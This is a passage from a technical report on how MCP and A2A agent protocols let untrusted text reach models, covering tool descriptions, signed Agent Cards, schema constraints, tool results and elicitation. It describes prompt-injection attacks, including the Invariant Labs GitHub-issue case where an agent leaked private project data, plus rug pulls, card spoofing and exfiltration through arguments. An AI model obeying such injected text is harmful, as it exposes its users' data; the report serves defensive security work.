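The evidence on filters is mixed. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and descriptions over 500 characters. It caught 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged nine of the 125 honest descriptions. Six of those nine legitimately tell the model to use a different tool. Useful descriptions often contain instructions, so an instruction is a poor sign of an attack. A more sophisticated filter might do better, such as MindGuard, which examines a model's attention patterns and has a reported precision of 94% to 99%. But it needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an online interface don't normally provide.

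The main objection to removing descriptions is that models use them to choose tools. A model could probably guess the purpose of a tool called `get_weather` with a `location` parameter. But without a description, it would not know that `execute_sql`, another example in the MCP specification, runs queries on Google Cloud Spanner. The loss would be worse in A2A. A client that removed all the prose from an Agent Card would be left with little more than identifiers, addresses and media types, and couldn't tell a route planner from a travel agent.

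Freezing avoids most of this objection, because the model can still read the approved text. Once the host has frozen a description, the server can't use it to send anything new, and the server had to write it without knowing what the user would ask. A malicious description can still contain a conditional instruction that a later reply could trigger, so whoever approves the text has to consider what it could lead the model to do.

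However, someone has to do this for every tool and every update. MCP allows a server to change its tools at any time, and the example tool list in the specification stays fresh for only five minutes. The effort seems worthwhile for a company that uses a few outside servers for important work. Such a company could also have its own developers rewrite the descriptions, so that none of the server's prose reaches the model. For a user who wants to try dozens of new tools, either approach removes much of the convenience that made MCP popular.

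### Signed cards, pinned definitions and untrusted annotations

MCP and A2A already have some protections for tool and agent descriptions, and researchers have proposed others. These protections help a client decide whose descriptions to trust and detect when the descriptions have changed, but they don't limit what the descriptions can contain.

The publisher of an A2A agent can sign its Agent Card. The publisher removes the signature field and any unneeded default values, writes the rest of the card in a standard form, and signs the result with a private key. The client prepares the card the same way and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered a description or an address after signing.

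The A2A Protocol specification makes signing cards optional and only recommends that clients verify a signature before they trust a card. AG2's *Card Signing* describes signing and verification as separate options that developers have to turn on.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that the signer is trustworthy. The signature can include a web address where the client can find the public key. An attacker who replaces the whole card can sign the new one and give the address of their own key, so the client has to know in advance which keys belong to agents it trusts. Ghumare similarly advises developers to verify the signature first and then decide separately whether to trust the organization behind it.

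Ghumare describes two attacks on cards identified by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In the first, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that clients send their requests to the attacker. Signatures can stop this if the client has the right key. In the second, the card's descriptions or example prompts contain instructions for the client's model. If the agent's owner wrote those instructions, the signature will still be valid. Ghumare gives no success rates for either attack. The MCP results are a reasonable guide to the second attack, since in both cases a model reads a stranger's description of a service, but they don't replace a test on Agent Cards.

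Shaikh and Montaruli recommend that MCP hosts use pinning, which means storing a hash, a short fingerprint, of each tool's description and schema when the host first receives them. If the fingerprint later changes, the host warns the user or rejects the tool. This guards against a "rug pull", in which a server offers harmless tools until people trust it and then changes the definitions. None of the frameworks in the study makes this comparison. The maintainers of MCP's software development kit rejected a report about rug pulls, saying that hosts should review tool calls instead. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how many attacks pinning would stop.

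Pinning accepts the first version of a description, whatever it contains. A fingerprint of the tools alone would also miss a change to the server's `instructions`, which can go straight into the system prompt. MCP lets a server offer different tools to users with different permissions, so an outside reviewer may not see the same list as a customer. Each host therefore has to pin the definitions its own users receive.

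Narrow fields such as tool annotations also have limits. Apart from the title, tool annotations consist of four hints: whether a tool only reads data, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it deals with the outside world. Each hint can be true, false or absent, which gives 81 combinations, or 6.3 bits. The specification fixes their meaning, so a server can't redefine them in a description. If a server omits a hint, the client should assume the worst, for example that the tool may be destructive.

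But these annotations can be false. A server can mark a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files, so clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. When the maintainers first discussed annotations, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a hint that it couldn't trust. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives a partial answer. If a company runs its own servers, its client can skip the confirmation step for tools marked as read-only. A client can also take more precautions after it uses a tool that reads from the outside world, since the output may contain an injection.

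Model Context Protocol reports that most clients trust any server the user has installed and don't distinguish any further. Many servers omit the annotations. Five proposals for new annotations were open in March 2026, including one from GitHub and OpenAI for labeling sensitive and untrusted data. The maintainers advise developers who need a guarantee, such as that a tool can't send data out, to use network controls or a sandbox, which work even when the server's annotations are false.

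## Arguments in tool calls

Arguments carry text from a model to a server, the reverse of tool descriptions. A model that has read a prompt injection can copy private data into an argument or call a tool to do something harmful. If the tool passes the argument to a second model, the injection can spread to that model too. A schema for the arguments can limit this only if it is narrow and the model has to follow it.

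### Schemas in the prompt

By default, a schema is only text that the model reads. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's service inserts tool definitions into the system message in a syntax the model was trained on. The model usually writes arguments that match the schema, but it can leave out a required field, invent a new one or use the wrong type. In an example from Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, a booking tool needs the number of passengers as an integer, but the model might send the string "two".

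OpenAI launched a JSON mode in 2023 that made its models more likely to produce valid JSON but did not guarantee that the output would match a particular schema. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (OpenAI, 2024) announced a feature that provides this guarantee. In OpenAI's own test of how well models follow complex schemas, a GPT-4o model using the feature scored 100%, while an older GPT-4 model without it scored under 40%.

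OpenAI and Anthropic now both let a developer mark a tool as `strict`. The vendor then uses constrained decoding to make the model's arguments fit the tool's schema.

### How constrained decoding works

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate program picks one. Constrained decoding changes that program without changing the model.

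Anthropic's example is a weather tool with two fields. `location` is a string with no limit, and `unit` is an enum of `celsius` and `fahrenheit`. If both fields are required, the process goes like this:

1. The vendor compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building every valid call. Simplified, the grammar is:

```
call ::= '{"location":"' text '","unit":"' unit '"}'
unit ::= 'celsius' | 'fahrenheit'
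text ::= any characters that JSON allows inside a string
```

2. As the model writes, a parser keeps track of the current position in the grammar. After `{"location":"New York","unit":"`, only one of the two labels can follow.
3. The program tests every token in the vocabulary against that position. It sets the probability of each token that cannot continue a valid call to zero. This list of allowed and blocked tokens is the token mask.
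4. The program scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, then picks a token. If p(t) is the model's probability for an allowed token t, the new probability is p(t) divided by the sum of p over all allowed tokens.
5. The parser moves to the new position, and the program repeats the last three steps until the call is complete.

Suppose that at the start of `unit` the model gives `kel` a probability of 0.50, `cel` 0.30 and `f` 0.10, with the other 0.10 spread over other tokens. The mask leaves only `cel` and `f`, which add up to 0.40, so their probabilities become 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 and 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. The user may well have asked for kelvin, but the tool will receive a valid request for a different unit.

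The mask barely restricts `location`, because almost any token can appear in a JSON string. The model can write any text until it produces the closing quotation mark. Constrained decoding therefore limits `unit` to 1 bit but doesn't limit how much information `location` can carry.

Masking one step at a time can also distort the model's probabilities. Suppose the model starts with `c` 60% of the time and `fahrenheit` 40% of the time. After `c`, it would continue to "centigrade" 90% of the time and to "celsius" 10% of the time. The full word "celsius" then has a probability of 0.06, and "fahrenheit" has 0.40. Choosing between the two in proportion to these probabilities would give Fahrenheit 87% of the time. But the mask allows `c` at the first step and blocks "centigrade" only afterward, so the program picks Celsius 60% of the time. This result is good here because centigrade is another name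 for Celsius, but it would be an error if the blocked word and the allowed word had only their first letters in common.

All of this runs on the model vendor's computers. An MCP server can't detect whether a client used strict mode, and the protocol requires servers to validate all tool inputs.

### What the strict modes accept

Each vendor supports only part of JSON Schema. The table's entries for OpenAI and Anthropic draw on each company's *Structured outputs*. The entries on what Google supports draw on the examples in its own *Structured outputs* and the keywords listed in its *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*. The entries on what Google lacks come from dottxt's *Provider Comparison*, which dottxt last checked in February 2026.

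| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the schema close every object? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must every field be required? | Yes, but a field can allow null | No, up to 24 can be optional | No |
| `maxLength` | Probably supported | Not supported | Not supported |
| `pattern` | Supported | Simple patterns only | Not supported |
| `minimum` and `maximum` | Supported | Not supported | Supported |
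| Effect of an unsupported keyword | Error | Error | Google ignores it |

Some of these entries are uncertain. OpenAI's list of supported keywords omits `maxLength`, but the same guide lists it among those that fine-tuned models "additionally" lack, which implies that other models support it. dottxt sells a competing product, and its table marks `anyOf` as unsupported by Google, although Google says it added the keyword. The Google column also describes JSON output in general, while for function calls Google has a mode setting instead of a strict flag. Google Cloud's *Function calling reference* describes an ANY mode that forces the model to call a function, and Tessl's *Function calling*, a third-party guide to Google's software kit, also lists a VALIDATED mode.

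Google reportedly drops `maxLength` silently, which is the riskiest behavior for a developer who relies on the limit, because the returned calls look as if Google had enforced it. A developer who gets an error knows that the limit won't work. Anthropic's software kits can remove unsupported limits before sending a schema. According to dottxt, they then add the limits to the field's description as text and check the response.

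Authors can work around some of the gaps. Anthropic does not support numeric ranges, so its flight-search example lists the permitted passenger counts, 1 to 10, as an enum. A pattern can replace a maximum length if the range is small. For example, `^[A-Za-z ,]{1,40}$` limits `location` to about 230 bits, but it would reject "Bogotá, Colombia", the sample value in OpenAI's weather tool, because of the accent.

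OpenAI also limits a whole schema to 1,000 enum values, so a single enum can carry at most about 10 bits. That is too small for the American version of ICD-10, the list of diagnosis codes, which has more than 70,000 entries. A strict schema could use a pattern to check a code's format, but ordinary software would have to look up whether the code exists.

Many developers never use the available limits. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* defines a smart-light tool with an integer `brightness`, but gives the range of 0 to 100 only in the description. The schema would accept 4,000. It could have included the range, because Google supports `minimum` and `maximum`.

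MCP servers write their own tool schemas, which makes strict mode harder for hosts to use. The schemas in the MCP specification's weather and database examples allow properties they don't list, so a host has to forbid these before it can use strict mode. If a developer doesn't set `strict`, OpenAI's newer interface, Responses, tries to convert the schema to fit strict mode and falls back to best-effort calls if it can't. The response then shows `strict: false`, which the host has to check for. Anthropic allows 20 strict tools per request, so a host that sends 24 tools, six from each of four servers, has to leave at least four unconstrained.

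Anthropic sets its limits partly because complex schemas take more computation to compile. Each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space, and the service stops compiling a schema after 180 seconds. Google warns that it may also reject very large or deeply nested schemas. In *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a post on Google's forum, a developer complained that the warning was too vague to design around.

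Even a strict call can break its schema. If the model refuses a request or reaches its token limit, the output may be incomplete or may not match the schema. Anthropic also does not guarantee the capitalization of enum labels, and advises developers to compare them without regard to case. If one letter in each of four labels could be upper or lower case, the field would have eight possible values and carry 3 bits instead of 2.

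### Custom tools and grammars

OpenAI also offers custom tools, which have no JSON schema. The model sends the tool a single string, which can contain anything. This is convenient for code, because the model doesn't have to wrap a program in JSON and escape every quotation mark. OpenAI's example is a tool called `code_exec`, described as "Executes arbitrary Python code."

A developer can give a custom tool a grammar, written as a regular expression or in Lark, a notation for describing languages. OpenAI then masks tokens as it does for a JSON schema. A grammar can describe things that JSON Schema handles badly, such as arithmetic expressions with nested brackets.

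OpenAI's example of a regular expression accepts timestamps such as "August 7th 2025 at 10AM". The tool's description specifies 24-hour time, but the expression requires the 12-hour clock with AM or PM. The Java version of the example requires exactly one space between the parts. It accepts about 2.8 billion strings, including impossible dates such as February 99, so a timestamp can carry up to 31.4 bits. The Python version allows any amount of white space between the parts, so the string has no maximum length and a model could encode a message as a sequence of spaces and tabs.

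OpenAI recommends explicit limits on repetition and white space, mainly because loose grammars can lead a model to produce long, repetitive output that is valid but meaningless. Open-source engines have similar controls. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* describes a free-text element whose length is limited only if the developer sets a maximum number of characters. If a function has no parameter schema, its arguments are unconstrained, according to XGrammar's *OpenAI Tool Call Schema*.

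### How often calls fit their schemas

A system that follows every schema it accepts is still of little use if it rejects most schemas, so *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured both how many schemas a system accepts and how reliably it follows them. It tested six constrained-decoding systems, including OpenAI's and Google's, on about 10,000 schemas from real use. The best system supported about twice as many schemas as the worst. Constrained decoding could also make generation up to 50% faster, because the program can fill in fixed text, such as field names, without running the model. These results are nearly two years old, and Google has since added support for several schema keywords.

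*Measuring tool input schema fidelity* (Hungerford, 2026) reports a newer test of how well models follow a schema without being forced to. Hungerford gave the same six tools to 24 models, with strict mode off where there was a choice. Each tool used a different feature of JSON Schema, such as enums or a rule that a call must contain exactly one of two fields. Each model had 20 attempts per tool, and a call passed if it fit the schema and used the feature correctly.

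Most models passed every time on most tools, but some weaker models consistently failed on a particular feature. Both Qwen models broke the exactly-one-field rule on every service that accepted the schema, and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed a test that larger Claude models passed. Results also depended on which company ran the model. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b failed every attempt at the enum tool on three hosting services and passed every attempt on two others.

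Two Gemini 3.1 models kept returning an option's display title instead of the required value. Hungerford found that Google's function-calling interface did not pass some of the values to the model, which had to guess them from other parts of the schema. A server author who lists the permitted values can't assume the model will receive them.

The main prompts made the task easier by supplying values that already fit the schema. When Hungerford repeated the test with more natural wording, 115 of 128 comparable results were identical. But Gemma 4 31B's pass rate on the rule requiring exactly one field dropped from 65% to zero.

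These results suggest that a strong model will usually produce valid calls from a schema in the prompt, but they don't guarantee it. Twenty passes out of 20 are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 14%, and none of the six features tested was a limit on length or numeric range. The prompts also came from someone who wanted valid calls, whereas an attacker can inject instructions to ignore the schema. Constrained decoding will enforce the schema even then.

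### Do format limits harm reasoning?

Narrow types might make models less capable. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, and that stricter formats generally did more harm.

Part of the effect came from the order of the fields. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not help. *Say What You Mean* (2024), a rebuttal from dottxt, repeated three of the tasks on a small Llama model with better-matched prompts. Structured answers did slightly better than free ones on all three. dottxt has a commercial interest in the result, but *JSONSchemaBench* also found that constrained decoding improved accuracy by up to 4%.

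Those experiments used older models. Many current models reason before they write a call, and Anthropic does not apply the grammar to that reasoning, so the model can work out what to do in free text before it writes the constrained arguments. Field order can still cause trouble when a schema includes a field for an explanation. Anthropic's service writes required fields before optional ones, so an optional `reason` will come after a required `answer` even if the schema lists `reason` first.

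The 2024 results are therefore a weak argument against narrow types today. A more serious problem is that a narrow type can exclude the right answer, as in the kelvin example. Adding null or "other" to the permitted values fixes this and adds less than one bit of information to the argument.

### Languages inside strings

A string can hold a statement in another language, so a valid call can contain any instruction that language can express. In an example from the MCP specification, a tool called `execute_sql` runs queries on a Google database and has two required parameters, `region` and `query`, both plain strings.

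The region is easy to constrain with an enum, which would reduce the field to 5.3 bits if the database ran in 40 regions. In the example, the client also copies the region into an HTTP header, where a gateway could reject an unknown value, though the specification doesn't require this check.

The query is much harder to constrain. A SQL query that lists today's orders and one that deletes them all are both strings, and JSON Schema has no way to describe what a query does. The only limits on its effects are the permissions of the database account and any checks in the server. A query can also leak information to whoever runs the server, because a model could put private data in SQL comments or quoted text.

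A query template removes most of this freedom. The developer writes the SQL in advance and leaves gaps for typed values. A tool for finding large orders might take a whole-number amount from 0 to 10,000 and a period of 7, 30 or 90 days, which gives 30,003 possible calls, or 14.9 bits. The database has to receive the amount and the period separately from the SQL, so that it never interprets them as part of the query. But each new kind of question needs a new template, and a major reason to let a model write SQL is so it can answer questions nobody planned for.

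As a compromise, a grammar could allow the model to read only one of five columns from one of three tables, for items below a whole-number price under 10,000. With fixed spacing and no leading zeros, it would accept 5 × 3 × 10,000 = 150,000 queries, or 17.2 bits. If the developer also lets the model search for a customer's name, the query contains free text again and needs a length limit. A grammar also can't determine which rows a user is allowed to see. It restricts the model's output only if the model's vendor applies it, so the server should parse each query against the same rules.

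Shell commands are harder to restrict than SQL. A developer can list the programs a model may run, but many common programs can start other programs or overwrite files with certain options. The list therefore has to cover options as well as program names.

A grammar does little to restrict what general program code can do. It can ensure that a Python program has correct syntax, but the program can still do anything Python can do. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever do something forbidden, such as send a file. Developers have to limit the program while it runs, for example in a sandbox with no network access and only the files it needs.

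The least restricted string is an instruction to another agent. In the restaurant example, the manager agent might have a tool that starts a subagent and takes two arguments, an enum of four roles and a string called `task`. The role carries 2 bits, while the task can carry everything the manager agent has read, including an injection from a supplier's web page, which the subagent will treat as a legitimate order from its manager.

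The restaurant could replace `task` with forms for particular jobs, such as a price check that takes a product number and a quantity. This works for routine jobs, but the manager agent could no longer delegate a job that nobody had foreseen. If the restaurant needs free-text instructions, it can still give the subagent fewer permissions than the manager, so that a bad instruction does less damage.

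### Agents that write code to call tools

Some agents write a program that calls several tools, instead of making one structured call at a time. Wang and colleagues proposed this in a 2024 paper on their CodeAct system and reported success rates up to 20 percentage points higher than with JSON or text calls. The approach also saves tokens. In November 2025 Anthropic gave an example in which an agent calling MCP tools through code used 2,000 tokens instead of 150,000, mainly because it loaded only the tool definitions it needed and kept intermediate data out of the model's context.

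In this design, the model fills in one parameter, a string of code. The host runs the code in a sandbox, where each tool appears as a function. The vendor can no longer constrain decoding to the tools' schemas, since it sees only the string. If the program passes a paragraph where a tool expects a number, the error appears when the program runs.

The client can still check arguments against the schemas at that point, because every call to an MCP server goes through the client before it is sent. The server must also validate them. Switching to code would remove the protection of a vendor's strict mode, but not that of a host's own validator.

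Code can reduce how much free text the model reads. For example, an agent may have to copy a meeting transcript from a document store into a customer database. With ordinary tool calls, the model reads the transcript as a result and writes it out again as an argument. A program can move the transcript directly from one tool to the other, so a prompt injection in it never reaches the model. The transcript is still copied into the database, where another agent may read it later.

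### SEP-2106 and more expressive schemas

*Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12* (McBride and Hungerford, 2026), known as SEP-2106, proposed allowing every JSON Schema 2020-12 keyword in MCP's tool schemas. The old definition allowed only `type`, `properties` and `required` at the top level of an input schema. It also loosened the rules for results, which can now be any JSON value.

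The change has a limited effect on individual fields. The old definition already allowed each property to have its own enum, maximum length or numeric range, so authors who left `query` as a plain string did so by choice.

The new keywords allow rules that involve several fields. One example in the proposal is a search tool that requires either an ID or a name, but not both. The schema requires a name to have at least one character but sets no maximum length. It also allows fields it doesn't define, so a call can include an ID and a page of text in a field called `note`.

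*Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) gives a stricter schema for bank transfers. It requires an approval code for transfers above $10,000 and doesn't allow the details of an internal transfer in a wire transfer. It also sets `unevaluatedProperties` to false, which rejects undefined fields even when an object's permitted fields are spread over several alternatives. The older keyword `additionalProperties` can't do this properly because it ignores fields defined in other parts of the schema.

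Caldeira compared this schema with one that gives the approval rule only in a description. In both cases, Caldeira deliberately left the code out of the agent's first attempt to transfer $12,500. With the strict schema, the server's error named the missing field, and the agent added the code from the user's prompt and succeeded. With the other schema, the agent learned only that the transfer had failed, and it stopped. Because the omission was deliberate, the demonstration doesn't show how often the stricter schema would help. That schema also contains the code itself, so a correct code doesn't prove that anyone approved the transfer. Caldeira warns that a real bank would have to verify approval on the server.

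Other software may not support schemas that use the new keywords. In Hungerford's test, Anthropic's interface and OpenAI's older one rejected any schema with the exactly-one-field rule at the top level, even with strict mode off. The official Python and TypeScript kits for MCP also don't validate these schemas faithfully by default, so a server's developer has to install a suitable validator. McBride and Hungerford prohibit software from automatically fetching parts of a schema from the network, and recommend rejecting a schema with missing parts. A validator that ignored a missing part could accept anything.

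SEP-2106 was meant to support common data formats and remove workarounds, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists it as a minor change. It does not require stricter schemas, so an input schema that consists only of `{"type": "object"}` is still valid.

### How many parameters have limits

The vendors' examples suggest that most tool authors don't limit argument values. The tool schemas on MCP's tools page declare four string parameters (two locations, a region and a query), none with an enum, a pattern or a maximum length. The first four functions in Google's function-calling guide have ten parameters in total. Seven are strings or lists of strings with no limit, including a date and a time, and two are numbers or lists of numbers with no range. Only the tenth, the color of a smart light, has a fixed set of values.

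These are teaching examples, which authors keep simple, so a count across public MCP servers would be much better evidence. But developers copy examples, and models that write code have probably learned from them.

The most effective way to limit what a model can enter in a parameter is to remove the parameter. OpenAI advises developers not to make a model fill in arguments that the program already knows. If a customer has selected an order from a menu, the refund tool should take no parameters, and the program should supply the order number. The model can then choose whether to request a refund, but it can't choose a different order or add text.

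## Results returned by MCP tools

A tool's result carries text from the server back to the model. The server writes this text after receiving the arguments, so it can tailor the text to the request, which it can't do in a tool description that the host has frozen. An honest server can also pass on harmful text, because results often contain web pages, emails or comments that strangers wrote.

### The result object

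The type definitions on the official Model Context Protocol site give the result of a finished tool call four main fields:

| Field | Type | Required | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| `resultType` | String | Yes | `complete` for a finished call |
| `content` | List of content blocks | Yes | Text, images, audio or documents |
| `structuredContent` | Any JSON value | No | Data that a schema can describe |
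| `isError` | True or false | No | Whether the tool failed (absent means false) |

The `resultType` field is a string, but the core protocol defines only two values for it, `complete` and `input_required`, and a client must treat any value it doesn't recognize as invalid. The field therefore carries 1 bit unless the client supports an extension that adds values.

The definition of the result object allows additional keys with any name and value, so a server could add a key called `advice` containing a page of text. Many clients would ignore it, but a client that copies the whole result into the model's context could include it.

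The `content` list can have any number of blocks, of five types:

| Block | What it holds | Other ways to carry words |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A string of any length | None needed |
| Image | Encoded image data | Writing in the picture |
| Audio | Encoded sound data | Speech |
| Resource link | The address of a document | Name, title and description |
| Embedded resource | A whole document, as text or binary data | The document's address |

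Each block can also have annotations for its intended audience (the user, the model or both), its priority and the date of its last change. A server can mark a block as meant only for the user, but the client decides what to do with that label.

Output schemas and structured content date from the 2025-06-18 revision, according to AutoControl's *New Features (2026-06-19)* (2026).

### Who has to check the result

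In MCP, a tool's output schema is optional. If a tool has one, the server must follow it, but clients are only advised to check results against it. The schema applies only to `structuredContent`, so a result can pass the check whatever its content blocks contain.

Model Context Protocol recommends that a tool returning structured content also return the same JSON as text in a content block, for compatibility with older clients. Servers must also "sanitize" their outputs, but the tools page doesn't specify what they should remove.

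The specification's own examples don't always follow its recommendation to repeat structured content as JSON in a text block. Of the three examples with structured content on the Model Context Protocol's tools page, only the weather example repeats the JSON exactly. The `list_users` tool returns an array of two users, each with an ID, a name and an email address, but its text block contains a sentence that leaves out both IDs: "Found 2 users: Alice (alice@example.com) and Bob (bob@example.com)." A shopping-basket example also pairs structured data with a sentence.

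The specification doesn't require anyone to compare the two versions. If the text is JSON, a client can parse it and check that the values match, but comparing a sentence with an array usually takes another model. If the supplier in the restaurant example ran an MCP server, the server could return `low` as structured content and something quite different in the text block. The result would be valid, and a log that kept only the structured content would not show the difference.

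The `list_users` schema would only weakly limit what text reaches the model, even if the model read only the structured version. All three fields are plain strings, and the array has no maximum length. A user who can choose their own display name could put an instruction in it.

### Which version the model reads

The specification doesn't settle which version a client should give its model, and clients differ. *What MCP clients actually do with tool results* surveys the source code of 18 open-source client projects. It counts one project twice because its Python and .NET versions behave differently.

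| What the model receives | Clients | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only `content` | 10 | Gemini CLI, Zed, Cline, LibreChat |
| Structured content if there is any, otherwise `content` | 4 | Codex, VS Code with Copilot Chat |
| Both | 4 | Google's Agent Development Kit for Python, opencode |
| Both, or structured content alone if `content` is empty | 1 | Hermes Agent |

An output schema does not limit what the model receives in the ten clients that use only `content`. Clients that forward both fields give the model the typed value along with text that no schema covers.

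Codex, VS Code and the other two clients that prefer structured content come closest to meeting the coverage condition, but they fall back to `content` when a result has no structured content. A hostile server can therefore get free text to the model by omitting the structured content, unless the client rejects the result for violating the tool's output schema. The survey doesn't report which clients make that check.

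The same product can also treat a result differently depending on how the model calls the tool. Codex gives its model only the structured content in conversation, but its code-running mode receives both versions. The agent goose uses `content` in conversation and prefers structured content when the model writes code. CrewAI passes on only the first text block, so its model never reads a warning the server puts in the second.

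The survey leaves out closed-source products, for which the evidence is thinner. OpenAI's *Reference* for ChatGPT apps states that the model receives both fields. But in *How 'content' and 'structuredContent' in the tool response is handed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that ChatGPT seemed to use only `structuredContent`. A bug report on Cursor's forum, *Cursor ingnores `structuredContent` from MCP result*, describes the opposite in a March 2026 version. Both reports are single users' observations, and either product may have changed since.

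Forwarding both versions can use many extra tokens. In the client survey's example, a table with about 250 rows and nine columns would enter the model's context twice. The survey recommends putting a short summary in `content` and the full table in `structuredContent`. This works tolerably in every client, but it departs from the official recommendation to repeat the JSON in `content`, and it means the two versions always differ.

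A proposal called SEP-2200 would make `content` the version of a tool result meant for models and discourage clients from forwarding structured content verbatim. Server authors would then know what the model reads. But `content` has no schema, so output schemas would do even less to limit what servers can send the model. The current draft of the tools page doesn't include this rule.

### How many servers use output schemas

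A client can prefer structured content only if servers send it, and few do. *Structured Content vs Content*, a companion survey, examined the code of 22 popular open-source servers:

| What the server sends | Servers |
|---|---|
| Only `content`, as JSON text | 8 |
| Only `content`, as prose, Markdown or another readable format | 10 |
| Structured content and text | 3 |
| Only `content`, after dropping the output schemas in its code | 1 |

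Nearly every tool in Apify's server declares an output schema, but none in GitHub's does. Supabase's developers wrote schemas for all their database tools, but a shared library removes them before the tool list reaches the client. Supabase instructs clients to parse the JSON from the text instead.

The survey covers servers chosen because they handled results in different ways, so 3 out of 22 is not an estimate for MCP as a whole. It also counts servers rather than tools. Even so, the code shows why structured content is rare. The framework behind the Firecrawl server has no way to return structured content. Stripe's server registers its tools with a form of the registration call that doesn't accept an output schema. Tavily's search API returns detailed JSON, but its MCP server converts this to prose before sending it. Prose is the right output for Context7, which supplies software documentation,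 because users want the text itself.

Server developers also have little reason to add structured content while so many clients read only `content`. They have to put anything the model needs in the text anyway, so structured content is extra work.

A server may declare a schema and not follow it. In *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, a developer on Apple's forum reported that a tool for listing open windows declared an output schema but returned no structured content, which MCP requires when a schema is declared. Complying would have made little difference to what the tool could send, because the schema requires only `message`, a string that describes the windows.

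### Results for a model and a user interface

The MCP Apps extension lets a tool display an interactive interface, such as a chart or a PDF viewer, inside a chat. The tool's result then has to provide data for both the model and the interface.

The Model Context Protocol documentation assigns `content` to the model and `structuredContent` to the interface, so that an app can receive a lot of data without filling the model's context. The Agentic AI Foundation also advises developers to keep `content` short, but warns that the model may or may not see the structured data.

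OpenAI's Apps SDK, its kit for building ChatGPT apps, instead sends both `content` and structured content to the model and the interface. It hides only the result's metadata from the model. OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep structured fields concise. One of its examples returns a list of saved recipes as structured content, with an empty `content` list. In Cline, the model would see only "(No response)" for this result.

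This disagreement has caused problems for developers. In *MCP Apps*, a post on Cursor's forum, a developer working on an app for the company Sanity reported that several clients had forwarded the interface's data to the model, and that the extra fields made models perform worse. The developer wanted to move the data into metadata, but Cursor removed the metadata before it reached the interface.

The interface can also send text to the model after the tool call has finished. Model Context Protocol's *Interface McpUiUpdateModelContextRequest* defines a message that adds content to the model's context. Each update replaces the previous one, and the host normally holds it until the user's next message. In ChatGPT, an interface can ask the host to post a follow-up message in the conversation. Because the server's developer supplies the interface, the server can use these messages to send the model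 content that the tool's output schema doesn't cover.

### Whole documents in a result

Resource links and embedded resources can bring documents of any length into a conversation. An embedded resource contains the document. A link gives an address for the client to fetch, with a name and an optional description that the client can show the model as a hint.

In the specification's example, a tool embeds the source file `main.rs` with the media type `text/x-rust`. The label identifies the file as Rust code but doesn't restrict its text. Even a valid Rust file can contain pages of prose in its comments. MCP lets the client decide how to present the file to the model or the user.

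A link lets the host decide whether to load a document before any of its text enters the context. The link can include the document's size, which the host can use to estimate how much of the context the document will fill. But the server can change the document before the client fetches it. The document may also be missing from the server's list of resources, so an administrator who reviewed that list may never have seen it.

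An output schema covers neither kind of block. The supplier's tool could declare a schema that allows only the four stock levels, return `low`, and still attach a 300-page contract.

### When the server needs more input

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* lists three kinds of request that a server can put in an `input_required` result: a question for the user (elicitation), a request for the client's list of root directories, and a prompt for the host's model (sampling). The client must have declared support for any kind the server sends.

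Sampling is the most direct way for a server to send free text to a model, because the server writes the prompt. In one example in the type definitions, the prompt is a request for the capital of France. The 2026-07-28 revision deprecated sampling and requests for root directories, but both will remain in the specification for at least a year.

In elicitation, a server usually asks the user to fill in a form. According to Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the request has a `message` explaining why the server needs the information and a schema describing the form. The schema can contain only strings, numbers, true-or-false values and lists of choices, with no nested objects, which makes forms easy for clients to display.

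These limits apply to the user's answer and do little to restrict the server's question. The server writes the message, the field names, their descriptions and any default values, all of which can be free text. The message is meant for the user, so the host can keep it out of the model's context, but it will enter that context if the host adds the exchange to the conversation.

A choice on the form can have a label that differs from its value. In one example, the user sees "Red" and the client sends `#FF0000`. A hostile server could label the value `approve` as "Ask me later", and a log of the values would record an approval the user never gave.

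Servers must not use forms to ask for passwords, access tokens or payment credentials. A client can't enforce this from the schema alone, because a string field called `name` will accept a password. Under the specification, the user has to notice such a request. Clients must show which server is asking, let the user review and change the answers, and offer a way to decline. When the client repeats the call, the server may ask again with a new message and a new form.

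To request a secret, a server must send the user to a web page. Before opening the page, the client must show its domain and get the user's consent. The user enters the secret on the page, so it never passes through the client or the model. The client's answer to the server has an `action` field with three values (accept, decline or cancel), which can carry up to 1.58 bits.

### Instructions that arrive in results

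In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through the results of GitHub's official MCP server. The attacker put instructions in an issue, a public comment thread about a software project. When the project's owner asked an agent to look at the open issues, the agent read the instructions and copied information from the owner's private projects to a public page. The server was working as designed when it returned the issue's text, and an output schema would have had to allow that text too. Giving the agent access to only the public project would have prevented the leak.

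Many other tools can deliver a stranger's text to a model. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an auditor could identify such tools without seeing a server's code or running it. Its system, MCPSEC, gives GPT-5.4 only the tools' names, descriptions and input schemas. The model infers where each tool probably gets its data and how that data could reach an agent's context. It then rates each path on whether the original text survives, how easily an attacker could write that text, whether the output could express an instruction, and whether the tool filters it.

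The researchers ran MCPSEC on 177 tools from 20 widely used servers. They built test attacks for the tools they could test safely, and confirmed 95 as vulnerable. MCPSEC had flagged 94 of these, while a simpler agent using the same model had flagged 81.

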